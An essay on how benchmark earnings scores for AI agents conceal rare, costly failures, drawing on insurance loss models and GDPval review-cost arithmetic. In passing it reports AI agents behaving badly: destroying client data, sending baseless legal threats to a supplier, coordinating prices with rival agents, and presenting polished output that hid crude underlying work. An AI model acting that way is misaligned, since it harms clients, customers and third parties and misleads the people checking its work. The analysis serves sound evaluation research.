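# What dollar-earnings metrics hide about the severe failures of AI agents

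## What earnings scores and failure tails are

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as files, databases, web browsers or payment systems. When a customer asks about a refund, an ordinary chatbot replies with text, while an agent with the right access can look up the booking, decide whether the customer qualifies and send the money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that does such multi-step work "with little to no human oversight". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's because people have fewer chances to step in before the mistakes take effect.

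A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking them. The simplest score is the completion rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes acceptably. Some benchmarks take their tasks from freelance marketplaces, where every job has a price, so they can also use an earnings metric, which adds up the prices of the jobs that the agent completes acceptably. *UpBench* (2025), for example, sums the historical payouts of an agent's successful submissions and treats the total as a rough measure of "earnings potential". The two scores can differ a lot. If a benchmark consists of a $50 bug fix and a $950 feature, an agent that completes only the bug fix has a completion rate of 50% but earns 5% of the money on offer.

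The earnings score is the sum of p × a over all jobs, where p is the price of a job and a is 1 if the grader accepts the work and 0 if not. No job can lower the score, whatever the agent did while working on it.

Real work has no such floor, because a run, meaning one attempt at one job, can leave the client worse off than if nobody had tried. The loss from a run is the monetary value of the harm it does to the client or to others, not counting the unearned fee. An agent can cause such harm without an attacker. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, lists hostile data as one risk that agents face and damaging actions that a model takes without any hostile input as another.

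### Frequency, severity and the tail

Insurers describe losses by their frequency, which is how often a harmful event occurs over a year or over some number of cases, and their severity, which is the size of the loss when one does occur. If the size of each loss does not depend on how many there are, the expected total loss is the average frequency times the average severity. The Actuarial Community's short course *Aggregate Loss Models* (2021) gives this as E(S) = E(N) × E(X), where N is the number of events, X is the size of each loss and S is the total loss.

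Ten claims of $100 cost an insurer the same as one claim of $1,000, but insurers track the number of claims as well as their amounts. Frees's *Frequency and Severity Models* gives several reasons. Frequency and severity often have different causes. Congested city traffic tends to produce many cheap collisions, while faster rural roads may produce fewer and worse ones. Contracts also treat frequency and severity differently. If a policyholder must bear the first $100 of every loss, the same $200 of damage leads to no payout when it comes from two losses of $100, and a $100 payout when it comes from a single loss.

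A loss distribution gives the possible sizes of a loss and their probabilities. Its mean is the average loss over many cases, and its tail consists of the rare, most costly losses. Claims from a public insurance fund in Wisconsin, which covers the buildings of towns, counties and school districts, show how little the mean can reveal about the tail. *Introduction to Loss Data Analytics*, an open actuarial textbook, calculates the average claim size for each of the 403 policyholders, out of 1,110, who made a claim in 2010. The median of those 403 averages is $4,951, while the mean is $56,330, more than eleven times as high. One claim of $12.9 million explains much of the gap. Without that policyholder, the mean drops to about $24,300.

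Averaged over all of the fund's policyholders, including those with no claims, severity rose from $4,572 in 2009 to $20,452 in 2010, while the number of claims per policyholder hardly changed, from 1.219 to 1.241. The 2009 average described an ordinary year fairly well but gave almost no indication of what one bad fire or storm could cost.

### Two agents with the same earnings

Agents A and B each attempt 1,000 jobs at $200, complete 600 of them acceptably, and earn $120,000. When A fails, its clients get no usable work and pay no fee, but they suffer no other harm. In 2 of its 1,000 jobs, B destroys data worth $100,000.

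| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Completion rate | 60% | 60% |
| Earnings | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Jobs in which data is destroyed | 0 | 2 |
| Loss per destructive job | none | $100,000 |
| Expected loss | $0 | $200,000 |
| Net result | $120,000 | −$80,000 |

B's severe failures have a frequency of 0.2% and a severity of $100,000, so the expected loss is $200 per job. B earns the $200 fee on only 60% of jobs, an average of $120 per job, which leaves an average net loss of $80 per job.

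The subtraction applies to someone who bears both the income and the damage, such as an operator that reimburses its clients. Without reimbursement, B's operator keeps the $120,000 and two clients lose $100,000 each. The subtraction also treats the fee as the value of the finished work. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agent systems for professional tasks, warns against equating pay or working hours with economic return, and a fee can understate that return as well as overstate it. If clients valued each finished job at $400, B's work would be worth $240,000 and the net result would be a gain of $40,000. The result is just as sensitive to the loss figures. At a $200 valuation, B breaks even if it destroys data in 1.2 jobs per thousand instead of 2. The earnings metric is $120,000 in all of these cases.

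The mean still doesn't show how losses are spread across clients. A different version of B might never destroy a database but ruin $500 worth of files in each of its 400 failed jobs. Its expected loss would again be $200,000 and its net result minus $80,000. But that loss would be spread evenly over 400 clients, whereas with the original B, 2 clients each lose five hundred times the fee and the other 998 lose nothing.

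The two versions of B also differ in how predictable the operator's losses are. If every job carries the same independent chance of a loss, the total loss over 1,000 jobs has a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the mean) of about $141,000 for the original B and less than $8,000 for the altered one. An operator could budget for the altered B's losses as a running cost, but the original B might lose nothing in one batch of jobs and $500,000 in another. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases, shows this difference. In the worst 1% of jobs, the average loss is $20,000 for the original B and $500 for the altered one.

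### What the total conceals

The original B is a case of rare severe harm. Benchmarks that report only average success also hide this kind of harm, whether or not they attach prices. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that deleting files lowers an accuracy score no more than a harmless formatting error does. They measure how often agents break rules and how serious the breaches are, but they leave the result out of their overall reliability score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look respectable in an average.

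The severity of a failure depends partly on exposure, which is the value of the assets an agent could damage in a given task. The same mistaken delete command costs nothing in a folder of copies and $100,000 in a client's only database. Benchmarks usually run in settings more like the folder of copies, for safety and repeatability, so a test can record the mistake without showing what it would have cost.

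Other harm goes unrecorded because no fee reflects it. This harm need not be rare or large, and it can occur in jobs that the agent completes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that control a payment wallet, gives a small, realistic example in which an agent values a company correctly after paying twice for the same filing. A grader who sees only the valuation would pass it, but the extra money is gone, and revising the answer does not reverse a settled payment. On its 80 payment tasks, the benchmark therefore compares the charges with the sellers' quotes, the goods delivered and the agent's own expense report. On its 76 financial research questions, it traces the agent's purchases to the answer and scores the answer against criteria written for that question.

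Third parties can bear such losses too. If the data that B destroys includes records of the client's customers, those customers are harmed by a job they didn't commission, and the job's price doesn't reflect their losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, makes the general point that a pass or fail mark carries no information about the value of the assets at risk, the cost of intervening or whether anyone could claim for the loss.

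An earnings total can also hide inconsistent results on the same task. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of 1,000 jobs. One completes the same 600 every time, while the other has a 60% chance of completing any given job on each attempt. Their expected earnings are identical. But if each agent attempts the whole set twice, the first will succeed twice on 600 jobs, and the second on about 360. Clients can learn which jobs not to send to the first agent, but they can't do this for the second, because a successful trial is little guide to its next attempt. This inconsistency doesn't necessarily cause losses, but it makes them harder to prevent because nobody knows which runs need checking.

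There is evidence that real agents tend towards the second pattern more than their scores suggest. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in a general-assistance benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it under the same conditions, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of gains in accuracy. The sample of tasks was narrow, with only 26 left in the customer-service benchmark after faulty ones were removed, so the size of the problem in other kinds of work is uncertain.

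### What the metrics were built for

Earnings metrics were built to measure capability, so it would be unfair to blame them for leaving out severe failures. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attached prices to software jobs to support research on economic impact, and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) was designed to track how much remote work AI can automate. For those purposes, a failed job can reasonably count as zero. A dollar total also gives difficult, expensive work more weight than trivial work, which a plain completion rate cannot do.

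The total is misleading when read as the benefit of deploying the agent. Casper and colleagues define validity as how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and a score can be valid for one claim but useless for another. The test supports the claim that the agent can do $120,000 worth of these jobs, which is about capability. The claim that a firm will be $120,000 better off if it hands these jobs to the agent is about deployment. That claim might be roughly true for agent A, before subtracting the cost of running and checking the agent, but it is wrong by $200,000 for agent B.

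A high earnings score is some evidence that an agent causes harm less often, because capable agents may also be careful ones. In customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent leading models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and each developer's most capable models complied best. The score is weaker evidence about severity, because the few serious breaches that remain, such as exposing private data, can do far more harm than the many small ones that have disappeared. The tests also relied on another AI model to judge the breaches, which adds its own error.

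The inference also depends on how a firm uses the agent. If a person reviews each piece of work before it takes effect, many of the agent's failures only take up the reviewer's time. If the same agent works unattended, its failures take effect directly. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Its earnings score would be the same in both roles. A client deciding whether to let B write to a live database needs to know how often B destroys data and what data it could reach. The client can't work out either from the $120,000.

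## How to read a dollar-earnings score

Agents A and B each earned $120,000 under a rule that uses only a job's price and whether a grader accepted the work. Real benchmarks obtain this information in different ways and also choose which jobs to include. Those choices determine how much an earnings total can reveal about losses.

### Software jobs with automated tests

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Their real payouts total $1 million and range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In some jobs the agent writes code, and in others it acts as an engineering manager and chooses between technical proposals. Miserendino and colleagues grade the code with end-to-end tests, which operate the finished software much as a user would. Experienced engineers triple-checked these tests. A management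 decision passes if it matches the original manager's choice.

The leading models of early 2025 failed most of the tasks. Later scores aren't strictly comparable with that result, because OpenAI revised the dataset in July 2025 so that agents no longer need an internet connection during a run. That need had been a primary source of variation in the scores.

An end-to-end test covers only the behavior its authors thought to check. Suppose an agent fixes a $50 bug on a shop's checkout page but accidentally makes the login page less secure. If the test never examines the login page, the agent earns the full $50. The management jobs have a similar gap. A firm that acted on a wrong choice might spend much of $32,000 building the wrong thing. That loss never occurs in the benchmark, because the agent works in a sealed-off software environment and nobody builds the proposal it picks.

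### Freelance projects with human graders

The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work, including animation, architecture, product design, music and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, most from Upwork freelancers who sold samples of their past work. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. Together the projects are worth $143,991, with a mean price of $632.60 and a median of $200. The freelancers reported these prices, giving either the fee they had earned or a fair estimate for redoing the work. About 5% of the projects have no price, so an agent can complete one without earning anything.

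Three human evaluators independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time and took 11.4 minutes on average. The index calls the resulting completion rate the "automation rate".

The evaluators had instructions to stop early and fail a project once they found a flaw that made the work unusable. This saves time, but nobody measures how much the bad work could have cost a client. In a review of about 400 evaluations, the most common problem was poor quality, in 45.6% of deliverables, followed by missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. The same score of zero applied to videos that ran for eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes, which any client would notice at once, and to floor plans that didn't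 match the client's sketches, which could be expensive if a builder worked from them.

### Autoflation and the free replacement

The index turns these grades into two money figures. "Dollars earned" is the total price of the accepted projects. The paper describes the maximum of $143,991 as "profit", although the formula subtracts neither the agent's running costs nor any damage. The other figure, "autoflation", estimates how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes when clients can use agents:

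autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) / Σ H

Here H is the human price of a project and A is the lowest cost at which any tested agent completed it acceptably. If no agent did, A is infinite.

Suppose an agent spends $2.34, the average cost of a deliverable in the original tests, on a $200 project. If the graders accept the work, the cost of the project falls from $200 to $2.34. If they reject it, the agent's cost, A, becomes infinite. The formula takes the smaller of infinity and $200, so the project still costs $200. Setting A to infinity therefore removes the failed attempt from the calculation instead of penalizing it.

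If an agent completes four of ten such projects at $2 each, autoflation is 1 − (8 + 1,200) / 2,000, or 39.6%. It would still be 39.6% if one of the six failed attempts had overwritten $5,000 worth of the client's files.

The formula therefore describes a client who spots every failure at no cost and then hires a freelancer at the original price, with no delay and nothing to repair. This client also knows in advance which agent will do each job most cheaply. Adding a reckless agent to the pool can raise autoflation but never lower it.

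Scale Labs, one of the index's two developers, runs a leaderboard titled *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* that reports a similar measure called "cost savings". Like autoflation, cost savings gives a failed project an infinite cost and a saving of 0%, but it averages the percentage saved on each project, so cheap projects count as much as expensive ones. If an agent completes a $50 job for $2 and fails a $950 job, cost savings are 48% and autoflation is 4.8%. Someone comparing two published savings figures needs to check which average each one uses.

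Leaving out the cost of failed attempts made little difference when an attempt cost $2.34, but it matters more now. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, describes budgets of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, against a median project price of $200. Fable 5 failed on 202 of the 240 projects. If every failed attempt had used its full budget, the failures would have cost $30,300, about a fifth of the value of the whole set. The actual cost was probably well below that, since the developers set the caps so that most projects would finish within them.

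Recognizing failures also takes effort, and an automated judge can miss many of them. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens the agent's work and the professional's, then decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The center tuned the judge on earlier models until its overall acceptance rate matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of the work of a newer model, GPT-5.5, while human graders accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge accepted 18.8% and human graders accepted 8.3%. If a client had used this judge to screen GPT-5.5's work, at least 65% of the projects it let through would have been unacceptable. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for comparing them.

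One GPT-5.5 project shows how such a mistake can happen. The brief asked for a bathroom redesign with a photorealistic picture of the result. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. A client would have to open the model to see the problem.

### A few projects hold much of the money

A mean price three times the median suggests that a few expensive projects make up much of the total value. The most expensive project in the Remote Labor Index cost $22,500, or 15.6% of the total. Half of the priced projects, about 114, cost $200 or less, so together they are worth at most about $22,800, roughly the price of that one project.

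In the first results, from October 2025, the top agent, Manus, completed six projects and earned $1,720. That was 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the money available, so it had mostly succeeded on cheap projects. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have earned thirteen times as much as Manus, with a completion rate of 0.4%. The actual rankings by completion rate and by earnings also differed, though less sharply. Grok 4 completed five projects and one version of GPT-5 completed two, but both earned $858.

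Earnings are also noisy when a few jobs account for much of the money. Suppose a benchmark has 99 jobs at $200 and one at $20,200, for a total of $40,000, and an agent has an independent 40% chance of completing each job. It completes about 40 jobs per run, give or take five. Its earnings average $28,120 when it completes the $20,200 job and $7,920 when it doesn't, so the same agent could earn more than three times as much on a second run.

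A short formula gives the size of this effect. If an agent has the same independent chance on every job, the share of the money it earns is as noisy as its completion rate would be on a test of n jobs, where

n = (Σp)² / Σp²

and p is the price of each job. If all prices are equal, n is simply the number of jobs. In the example above, n is about 4, although the test has 100 jobs. In the Remote Labor Index, the $22,500 project alone limits n to 36 at most, and the variation among the other prices reduces it further. SWE-Lancer depends less on any single job, because its $32,000 feature is only 3.2% of the total. Anyone with the results for individual jobs can make a simpler check by removing the most expensive one and seeing whether the ranking changes.

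The jobs that account for most of the income don't necessarily account for most of the losses, because the damage a failed job can do doesn't have to rise with its price. A $50 bug fix may involve the code that takes a shop's payments, while a $22,500 design project may involve only drawings.

### What selection removes

Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories, and the Remote Labor Index ended up with projects from 23 of them. Mazeika and colleagues wanted projects that an agent could do alone and that evaluators could grade on the spot, so they left out several kinds of work:

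- work that requires interaction with the client, such as customer service or tutoring
- work on services that the client is running, such as testing a live website
- team projects and open-ended contracts
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's position in search results
- work that graders can't easily inspect in a web-based viewer, such as back-end development, meaning the server code and databases behind an application

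These rules make sense for a standardized test, and some of them exclude harmless work. For example, they exclude content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. But they exclude much of the work in which an agent could damage something a client depends on. The final categories also omit database administration, network administration and bookkeeping.

In most of the remaining tasks, the agent receives a folder of files and returns another. Agent B would have no client database to destroy in these tasks, so even a perfect record would not show how it behaves when it has access to one.

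Grading work immediately also hides harm that appears later. The index includes some contract law and architecture tasks, where a mistake may go unnoticed until someone relies on the contract or builds from the plan. An evaluator with 20 minutes might miss the mistake and credit the agent with the full price.

### A score that can fall

Businesses count their losses as well as their sales. Anthropic had a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Each of those sales would raise a benchmark score based on the shop's total sales but lower one based on its net worth.

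Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that experiment, uses the second kind of rule in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is its net worth at the end, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold goods. A score below $500 means the agent lost money.

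Each model ran the business five times, and one person did so once:

| | Mean net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 |

Sonnet's mean was more than four times its starting money, but its net worth grew in only three of its five runs. o3-mini's net worth grew in four of five, but its mean was less than half of Sonnet's. An owner who could make only one attempt might reasonably hesitate between them, and five runs are too few to show which is the better choice. The human's worst run is also their only run, so the table can't show how much people vary.

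In its shortest run, Sonnet believed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. By then it had lost $24 in fees and had $476 left, which matched the lowest score of its five runs. The agent's behavior had broken down completely, but the loss was small because it controlled little money and had stopped spending it. The benchmark also ends a run if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row, so its design keeps an agent from losing much more than its initial $500.

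The accounts also cover only the owner's money. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its payment without delivering. The agent sent daily threats of legal action and eventually demanded $30,926.50. The supplier was simulated, but a real one might have had to hire a lawyer, and the agent's net worth would not have included that expense.

The current version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest or hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts. The headline figure is again an average over five runs, so it can be high even if one of the five businesses was ruined.

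Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Andon Labs test in which three models ran rival machines and began to coordinate their prices by email. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If coordination raises prices, the benchmark records the customers' loss as the agent's income.

A benchmark can include some harm to others by putting a price on it. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan for 180 simulated days. Expired stock loses all its value, and the agent pays a fine of 1,000 yuan, or 2.5% of its starting cash, for each expired product it sells. Four of the five agents ended up with less than a simple rule-based program for managing stock. An earnings total could have hidden that result because it includes sales but not waste.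 However, the designers chose the size of the fine, and a different amount could change the scores of any agents that sell expired goods.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best completion rate on the Remote Labor Index has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) reports the latest figure, 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

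| Agent | Completion rate | Projects failed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 230 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 225 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 220 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 202 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | about 141 |

Agents can now do a large share of this work to a professional standard, which they couldn't do in 2025. Better models account for only part of this improvement. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. It found the critic useful because agents tend to overrate their own output.

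An agent that completes 41.3% of the projects doesn't necessarily earn 41.3% of the money. Success or failure on the $22,500 project alone would change the earned share by 15.6 percentage points. The two figures may be closer than they were for Manus, since the Center for AI Safety found that the newer models succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones, and long projects in this dataset tend to be expensive.

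We can infer less about losses from the rise. The number of failed projects fell from 234 to about 141, a drop of 40%. If the average failure did as much harm as before, total losses on this set of projects would also fall by 40%. But if the average failure did 66% more harm, total losses would not fall at all. The index doesn't measure harm per failure, which could have moved either way. More capable agents may avoid the worst mistakes, but their failures may also be harder to spot, as with the bathroom picture, so that people end up relying on more bad work.

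Clients will also give agents more work as the agents improve. Few firms would have given real jobs to an agent that failed 39 times out of 40, so its failures did clients almost no harm. An agent that completes about four jobs in ten may be worth using, and a firm that gives it 1,000 similar jobs should expect nearly 590 failures. If the firm also gives it access to live systems, those failures will happen in a setting that the Remote Labor Index deliberately excluded.

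## How to add the cost of bad work to a savings estimate

Autoflation, the Remote Labor Index's savings figure, assumes that the client can recognize failed work at no cost. A more realistic estimate has to include the time it takes to check the agent's work, the cost of redoing what fails, and the harm from bad work that the checker misses. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has figures for checking and redoing work, and a rough frequency for the worst failures.

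### Tasks and blind comparisons

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each. The published results come from 220 of these tasks.

To grade a model, an expert from the same occupation reads the request, looks at two or more unlabeled pieces of work and ranks them. The model wins if the expert prefers its work to the human professional's. One comparison takes over an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which was which because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

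GDPval's graders judge whether the AI's work is better than an experienced professional's, which is a stricter test than the Remote Labor Index's. Work that loses this comparison can still be useful.

### From 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times cheaper

When it launched the benchmark, OpenAI wrote in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times more cheaply than experts. That figure counts only the fee for running the model, not the cost of human oversight. For GPT-5, the ratio in the paper is 474. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, which costs $361 at the median wages for their occupations, so GPT-5's fee was about $0.76 per task.

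Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate the cost of a more careful procedure, "try once, then fix it". A professional runs the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost of a task is

C = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's fee, R is the cost of the review, w is the model's win rate and H is the cost of the human work. Software that tracked the graders showed that they took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, which costs $86. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so

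C = 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

The saving is about $54 a task, or 15%. Most of the apparent advantage disappears because the professional pays for a review on every task and still does 61% of them by hand.

By the same formula, this procedure saves money only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 24% here. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so checking its work cost more than it saved.

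The $86 may be too low for ordinary use because the graders could compare the model's work with a professional's version, which someone reviewing a model's draft at a firm usually doesn't have. But the paper notes that people would review faster with practice and would write better instructions after a failed attempt.

The formula has no term for the cost of a reviewer approving something harmful. The authors acknowledge that their analysis "does not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes", which they say can be far higher in certain fields.

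### How bad the losing work was

An appendix to the paper has some of the missing information. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human expert's and asked other experts to rate how bad they were.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used, such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer | about 3% |
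| Bad | Unfit for use but not dangerous, such as irrelevant or incoherent work | about 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was better | about 48% |
| Model better | The new rater disagreed with the original grade | about 23% |

The paper gives 29% for bad and catastrophic work together, and the 26% and 48% follow by subtraction.

Less than a third of the losing work was unusable by these ratings. If a firm's reviewers could tell which work was unusable, the firm could redo only that work, which is about 18% of all tasks instead of 61%. Its expected cost would be about $151 a task, and it would save about $210. The estimated saving of $54 is therefore cautious for a firm that doesn't need its work to match an expert's.

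### The loss that cancels the saving

The calculation below combines the paper's cost formula with its severity ratings. The paper doesn't do this, so the break-even figures are illustrations, not GDPval results.

If 61% of deliverables lose and 3% of those are catastrophic, the catastrophic share of all tasks is

q = 0.61 × 0.03 = 0.0183

or about 1.8%, roughly one task in 55. Let m be the share of this catastrophic work that the reviewer misses, and L the average loss when that happens. A missed deliverable costs L, but it also spares the professional the $361 of redoing the task. The saving per task is then

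S = 54 − q × m × (L − 361)

It reaches zero when

L = 361 + 54 / (q × m)

If review misses all catastrophic work, m is 1 and the saving disappears once a catastrophe costs about $3,300. If review misses one in ten, the break-even cost is about $30,000. The table also shows the break-even losses for a firm that redoes only unusable work.

| Catastrophic work that review misses | Break-even loss if the firm redoes all losing work | Break-even loss if it redoes only unusable work |
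|---|---|---|
| All | $3,300 | $11,900 |
| Half | $6,300 | $23,400 |
| One in ten | $30,000 | $115,000 |

A firm can compare these figures with the damage a bad document could do in its own business. For example, a poor slide deck for an internal meeting is unlikely to cost $3,300, but a wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than $115,000.

L is an average, and the catastrophic category includes both insulting a customer and causing physical injury. Suppose nine in ten catastrophes cost $500 each and the tenth costs $50,000. The average is then $5,450, so a firm whose reviewers missed every catastrophe would lose money overall, even though most of them cost only $500.

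Rerunning the model doesn't raise the break-even loss. If the professional keeps rerunning it until a result passes review, the paper's formula gives a saving of about $139 a task instead of $54. But each new attempt is another chance for catastrophic work to pass review. If a catastrophe costs $3,300 and the professional misses every one, an extra attempt costs as much on average as the human work it saves, so the saving falls to zero at the same loss as with a single attempt. This assumes that every attempt has the same chances of success and catastrophe.

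Merely bad work can also use up the saving because it is far more common, at about 16% of all tasks. If half of it got past the reviewer and each case cost $1,000, the expected cost would be about $51 a task, nearly all of the $54 saved.

The calculation has the same structure as a formula in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences. *R-BED* multiplies the probability of a failure by the probability that it still causes harm after all controls have acted, and then by the severity of the harm. Review is only one of those controls. A colleague might later catch an error that review missed, or nobody might use the document. If only one missed catastrophe in five caused harm, the $3,300 threshold would rise to about $16,600 per harmful case.

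### How much bad work reviewers miss

GDPval didn't measure m, and results from other fields vary widely. Peer reviewers of scientific papers often miss major errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI in science, describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. Brief training helped only a little.

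Experts checking an AI system's judgments did somewhat better in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of automated ratings for teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted, but also rejected 10% of the correct outputs. If a GDPval reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of GPT-5's winning work, redoing it would cost about $14 a task, a quarter of the saving.

The figures for medical notes are more encouraging. According to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about one in eight of these errors remained. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false entry,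 and the least experienced one left it in. A single error is weak evidence of how often doctors catch such mistakes.

The type of error probably explains some of this variation. Almost any reviewer would notice an insult to a customer, but errors in a spreadsheet can be much harder to spot. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking work, found that Claude Opus 4.6 produced financial models that looked promising, but most of their key values were typed in instead of calculated by formulas. Anyone who changed an assumption in such a model could get a wrong answer without warning.

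Omissions are even harder to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal a missing precedent or fact, because nothing in the draft points to it, so the reviewer has to redo the research to find it. If that were true of a GDPval task, a dependable review would cost close to the full $361 instead of $86, which would eliminate the saving.

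AI reviewers may be a cheap way to reduce the number of missed errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the cost of following up the systems' warnings is unknown.

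The share of errors missed also depends on how much checking a firm does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that could look up lines of a company's accounts to check an AI-written brief. The reviewer caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so a full check saves more time than it takes when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

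The same reasoning applies to a firm considering using GPT-5's work without reviewing it. If an $86 review catches 90% of catastrophic deliverables, it pays for itself through prevented catastrophes alone when each would cost more than about $5,600. If it catches only 44%, as in the teaching-video study, the threshold is about $11,000. Both thresholds would be lower if the firm also counted the ordinary bad work that its reviewers stopped.

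### How uncertain the 3% is

The paper's text doesn't give the number of severity ratings the experts made. If there were 100 and 3 were catastrophic, a standard 95% interval for the true share would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If review caught nothing, the break-even loss could then be from about $1,400 to $15,000.

Raters also disagree. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, and 23% of the severity ratings reversed the original verdict. Judging how serious an error is may be no easier. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged whether analyses by AI agents contained major errors. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If half of GDPval's "catastrophic" labels were mistaken, the $3,300 threshold would rise to about $6,300.

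The break-even loss could be lower because the severity raters looked only at work that had lost. A deliverable with a dangerous error could have won its comparison and never been rated. Suppose 1% of GPT-5's winning deliverables were catastrophic, and reviewers approved all of them because they preferred that work. If review also caught none of the catastrophes in losing work, the break-even loss would fall from $3,300 to about $2,700. If review missed only one in ten of the catastrophes in losing work, the break-even loss would fall much further, from $30,000 to about $9,500, because that review wouldn't prevent losses from the winning work.

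The paper's definition of a win adds a smaller uncertainty. Only work that graders rated better than the human's counts as a win, so the 61% may include some ties. Because the severity raters saw only losses, catastrophic work could be slightly rarer than 1.8% of tasks.

The raters predicted harm rather than observing it, because nobody used these deliverables. Real losses depend on what a firm does with a document, so estimates of L have to come from elsewhere, such as recorded incidents. GDPval's tasks leave out personal data, proprietary software and communication with other people. The 3% therefore covers harmful documents but not harmful actions, such as agent B's destruction of a client's database. The formula also treats the human's own work as free of serious errors, which favors the human.

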